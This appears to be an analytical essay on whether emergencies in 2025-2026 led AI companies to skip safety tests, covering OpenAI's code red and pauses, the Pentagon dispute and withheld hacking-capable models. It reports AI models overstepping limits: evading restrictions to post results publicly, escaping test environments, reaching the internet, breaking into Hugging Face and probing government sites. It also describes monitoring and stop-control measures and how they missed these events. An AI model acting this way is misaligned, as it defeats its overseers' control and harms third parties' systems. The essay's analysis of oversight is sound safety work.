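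After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI, moving staff and computing power to ChatGPT and postponing other projects. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

Accounts differ on whether the code red hurried the launch. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that it had helped but was not why the model came out that week. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, adds that some customers had been trying the model for several weeks, which would mean OpenAI had finished it before the code red. But *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* quotes unnamed sources who said OpenAI had planned to launch later in December and moved the date up because of competition.

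Both accounts could be true. OpenAI could have had a finished model and brought its launch forward by up to about three weeks. METR had about that long to test GPT-5, so a change of that size could matter if testers had been counting on the time.

Some employees reportedly asked for a later launch, but OpenAI went ahead, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. They wanted time to improve the model, and the report does not mention safety tests. Simo denied that the release was rushed and said GPT-5.2 was safer than its predecessors, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). The improvements she listed concerned users' mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They give little indication of whether OpenAI tested for hacking or misalignment as thoroughly as before. Customers who tried the model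 early, such as the legal AI company Harvey, were checking whether it was useful.

OpenAI had declared code reds before. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen said the company does so when it wants staff to concentrate on one goal. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI expected to end this one in January. OpenAI thus uses code reds as a temporary, recurring management tool. If a safety framework allowed waivers in any emergency the chief executive declared, OpenAI could have used them several times already.

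### The Pentagon dispute and the Iran war

In early 2026 the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The American and Israeli war on Iran began the next day.

The dispute was about what the military was allowed to do with a model, and neither side is known to have asked to waive a test. Testing was indirectly relevant because Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person in control. Tests could help settle that question, but the two sides argued mostly about who had the right to decide.

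During the war the military used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Claude. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike had killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Press accounts blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir said no evidence showed its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

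It is not publicly known whether officials waived any test for Maven or the models in it. The board that removes obstacles to military AI could have waived tests without publishing its decision. But officials may not have needed a waiver, because the Pentagon's special review covers autonomous weapons, and a system whose targets a person approves would probably fall outside it. A war can also push a system already in service far beyond the workload its testers had in mind without anyone breaking a rule. It is also not known how the department tested the models that replaced Claude, which it had a reason to bring in quickly.

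### Models held back because they could hack

Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations that could use the model to secure their own software. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use. Its later releases also kept Fable models public and Mythos models restricted. A restriction introduced because of one model's hacking ability has become Anthropic's normal practice, so exceptions that add caution can become routine too.

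By late June the American government had stepped in twice. It placed export controls on Claude Fable, which delayed the model's deployment, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. The essay gives no date or reason for the controls, so it is unclear how they relate to the 9 June launch. The government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with separate approval for each customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

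These delays are the opposite of an emergency suspension of testing, but they don't necessarily add any testing. Approving customers one by one controls who uses the model, which helps against hackers but does nothing about a misaligned model. A delay helps with misalignment only if testers use the time to test the model, and there is no public account of what extra tests, if any, the government wanted for GPT-5.6.

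A company can also use a model while delaying its public release. Anthropic's staff had been working with a first version of Mythos since 24 February. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such delays leave the public and most researchers with little idea of what the best models can do. Its author would have released Mythos soon after training, but accepts that withholding a model that could enable catastrophic misuse probably reduces the danger in the short term. Defenders need time to repair their software against hacking, so Anthropic's choice looks reasonable on that risk if the repairs are made during the delay.

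### OpenAI's pauses, in order

OpenAI interrupted its own work several times in 2026. News reports give different counts, but the company's posts show the order in which most of the interruptions happened.

The first interruption involved a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let some staff use it under supervision, and it behaved in ways that pre-release tests had not caught. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions instead of single actions.

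OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and everything they missed was minor. This was a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had built the safeguards with those failures in mind. The company restored limited access several weeks before publishing the post on 20 July.

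Meanwhile, other research models were getting out of their test environments. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed some of this, including unauthorized internet access. In early July, a different group handled a related security incident without knowing how significant the team's observations were. The group fixed the weaknesses it found, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. Within days, the models had broken into systems at Hugging Face. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, and that two days later the company disclosed its part in what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident".

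Nobody waived a test before this breach. It looks much more like the shuttle cases, in which people saw a warning, fixed the immediate cause and carried on. It also involved structural secrecy, because the leaders who handled the July incident lacked information that a team in the same company had.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it concentrated them on the work it thought most dangerous and did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors the company had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident.

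After the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools in its research systems wherever they might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this pause on 18 August but described it in the past tense. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause began no later than 4 August.

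The pause began before the company had its second reason for concern. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. So the Hugging Face breach probably started the pause, and the findings about Astra added to the case for caution. OpenAI then paused any work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and expanded the tests of Astra's safeguards. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

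Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort not to release misaligned models.

In the next incident, on 20 September, a model in training reached the public internet through a gap in OpenAI's controls. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

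OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the wider halt seems to have been shorter. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that it began on Friday 25 September. Earlier that day, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. If Condon's date is right, OpenAI stopped one run for eleven days and everything else for about six.

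On 28 September OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The release gate worked as intended, but the delay came three days into a very public halt, when releasing the model would have been awkward anyway. Jain's statement doesn't include a score or the name of the test that GPT-6.1 failed.

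### An emergency that did suspend tests

In July and September, OpenAI suspended safety tests because of a crisis. The tests themselves had become dangerous, since a model trying to solve a hacking problem can attack real systems if it gets out. The danger in an emergency suspension comes from using an untested model, but OpenAI stopped the training and much of the use that the tests were meant to make safe at the same time as it stopped the tests.

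The order in which work restarts also matters. If training had resumed first, OpenAI would have been building more capable models while its tests were still suspended. In August the company said it was moving safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments before other research, which is the right order.

At NASA, Mulloy waived his launch constraint before each flight by explaining why the latest O-ring damage was acceptable. In September, by contrast, after an assumption in its safety case failed, OpenAI set two conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and it had to attack the system again to look for others. OpenAI could not meet either condition by pointing out that the incident had done no harm.

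### The rules that followed

OpenAI's August rules require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. The monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work.

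The November rules cover three stages (research, use by OpenAI's staff and public release) and require a review before a model moves from one to the next. Models train without a connection to the live internet, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. For other problems, OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. Under the August timetable, a model could act for up to an hour after detection before anyone had to give it.

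On paper, testing at OpenAI is therefore stricter than it was before the crisis and starts earlier. NASA also had stricter rules after *Challenger*, but within three years it was trying to save money on them. OpenAI's monitoring could become a similar target for savings, since it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

OpenAI has already provided a small example of how such trimming might start. It said in July that it had made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative and had since been adjusting them to interrupt staff less often, without weakening them. That may be sensible, because people learn to ignore a monitor that keeps raising false alarms. OpenAI could show that the safeguards are no weaker by publishing how many of the original failures they still catch after each adjustment.

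### Why some alarms hurry a release and others delay it

Two of the ten alarms pushed towards a faster release, seven led to a delay or a pause, and the effect of the tenth, the war, is unknown. The difference follows from what people feared, because each week of testing worsens the threat from a rival, while an earlier release does not reduce the threat from the company's own model.

These totals probably make companies look more careful than they are, because a company that quietly dropped a test during a code red would have no reason to tell anyone. OpenAI announced its pauses and had good reason to, since they showed it was responding to concerns from lawmakers and its own researchers. Google did not announce its green lane, which became public because someone showed the slides to a newspaper.

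Governments have also both sought and opposed delays. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6 in June, but in September Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. The defence strategy of January 2026 treats tests as obstacles, while civilian officials asked for a staggered release. Officials will worry about delay if they see AI mainly as a weapon in a race, and about release if they are thinking about hackers.

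None of the ten cases involved both fears at once. The hardest decision would come in an emergency such as a huge cyberattack, when an untested model might be the best defence but might also be dangerous. Project Glasswing is the closest example so far, because Anthropic gave defenders a powerful model while withholding it from the public. But Anthropic did this before any such attack and had time to choose who got access.

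### How little ten cases can show

Even if none of these ten alarms led anyone to skip a required test, the true rate could still be as high as about one skipped test for every four alarms. The calculation used earlier for the shuttle's 24 safe flights gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent.

The real uncertainty is larger because the ten cases are far from independent trials. Six involve OpenAI, all within ten months, and several had the same cause. It is unclear from public evidence what happened to testing during the war or under the export controls on Fable. Most of the detail about the pauses comes from OpenAI, although METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident and published their own report.

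The stakes were also lower than in the scenarios that people worry about most. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain could lose its lead over a Chinese rival if it paused. OpenAI's wider halt in September delayed it by about a week, and its reinforcement learning pause in the summer delayed it by two. A company can absorb delays that short without losing its position, so these pauses are weak evidence about what it would do if stopping meant falling behind permanently.
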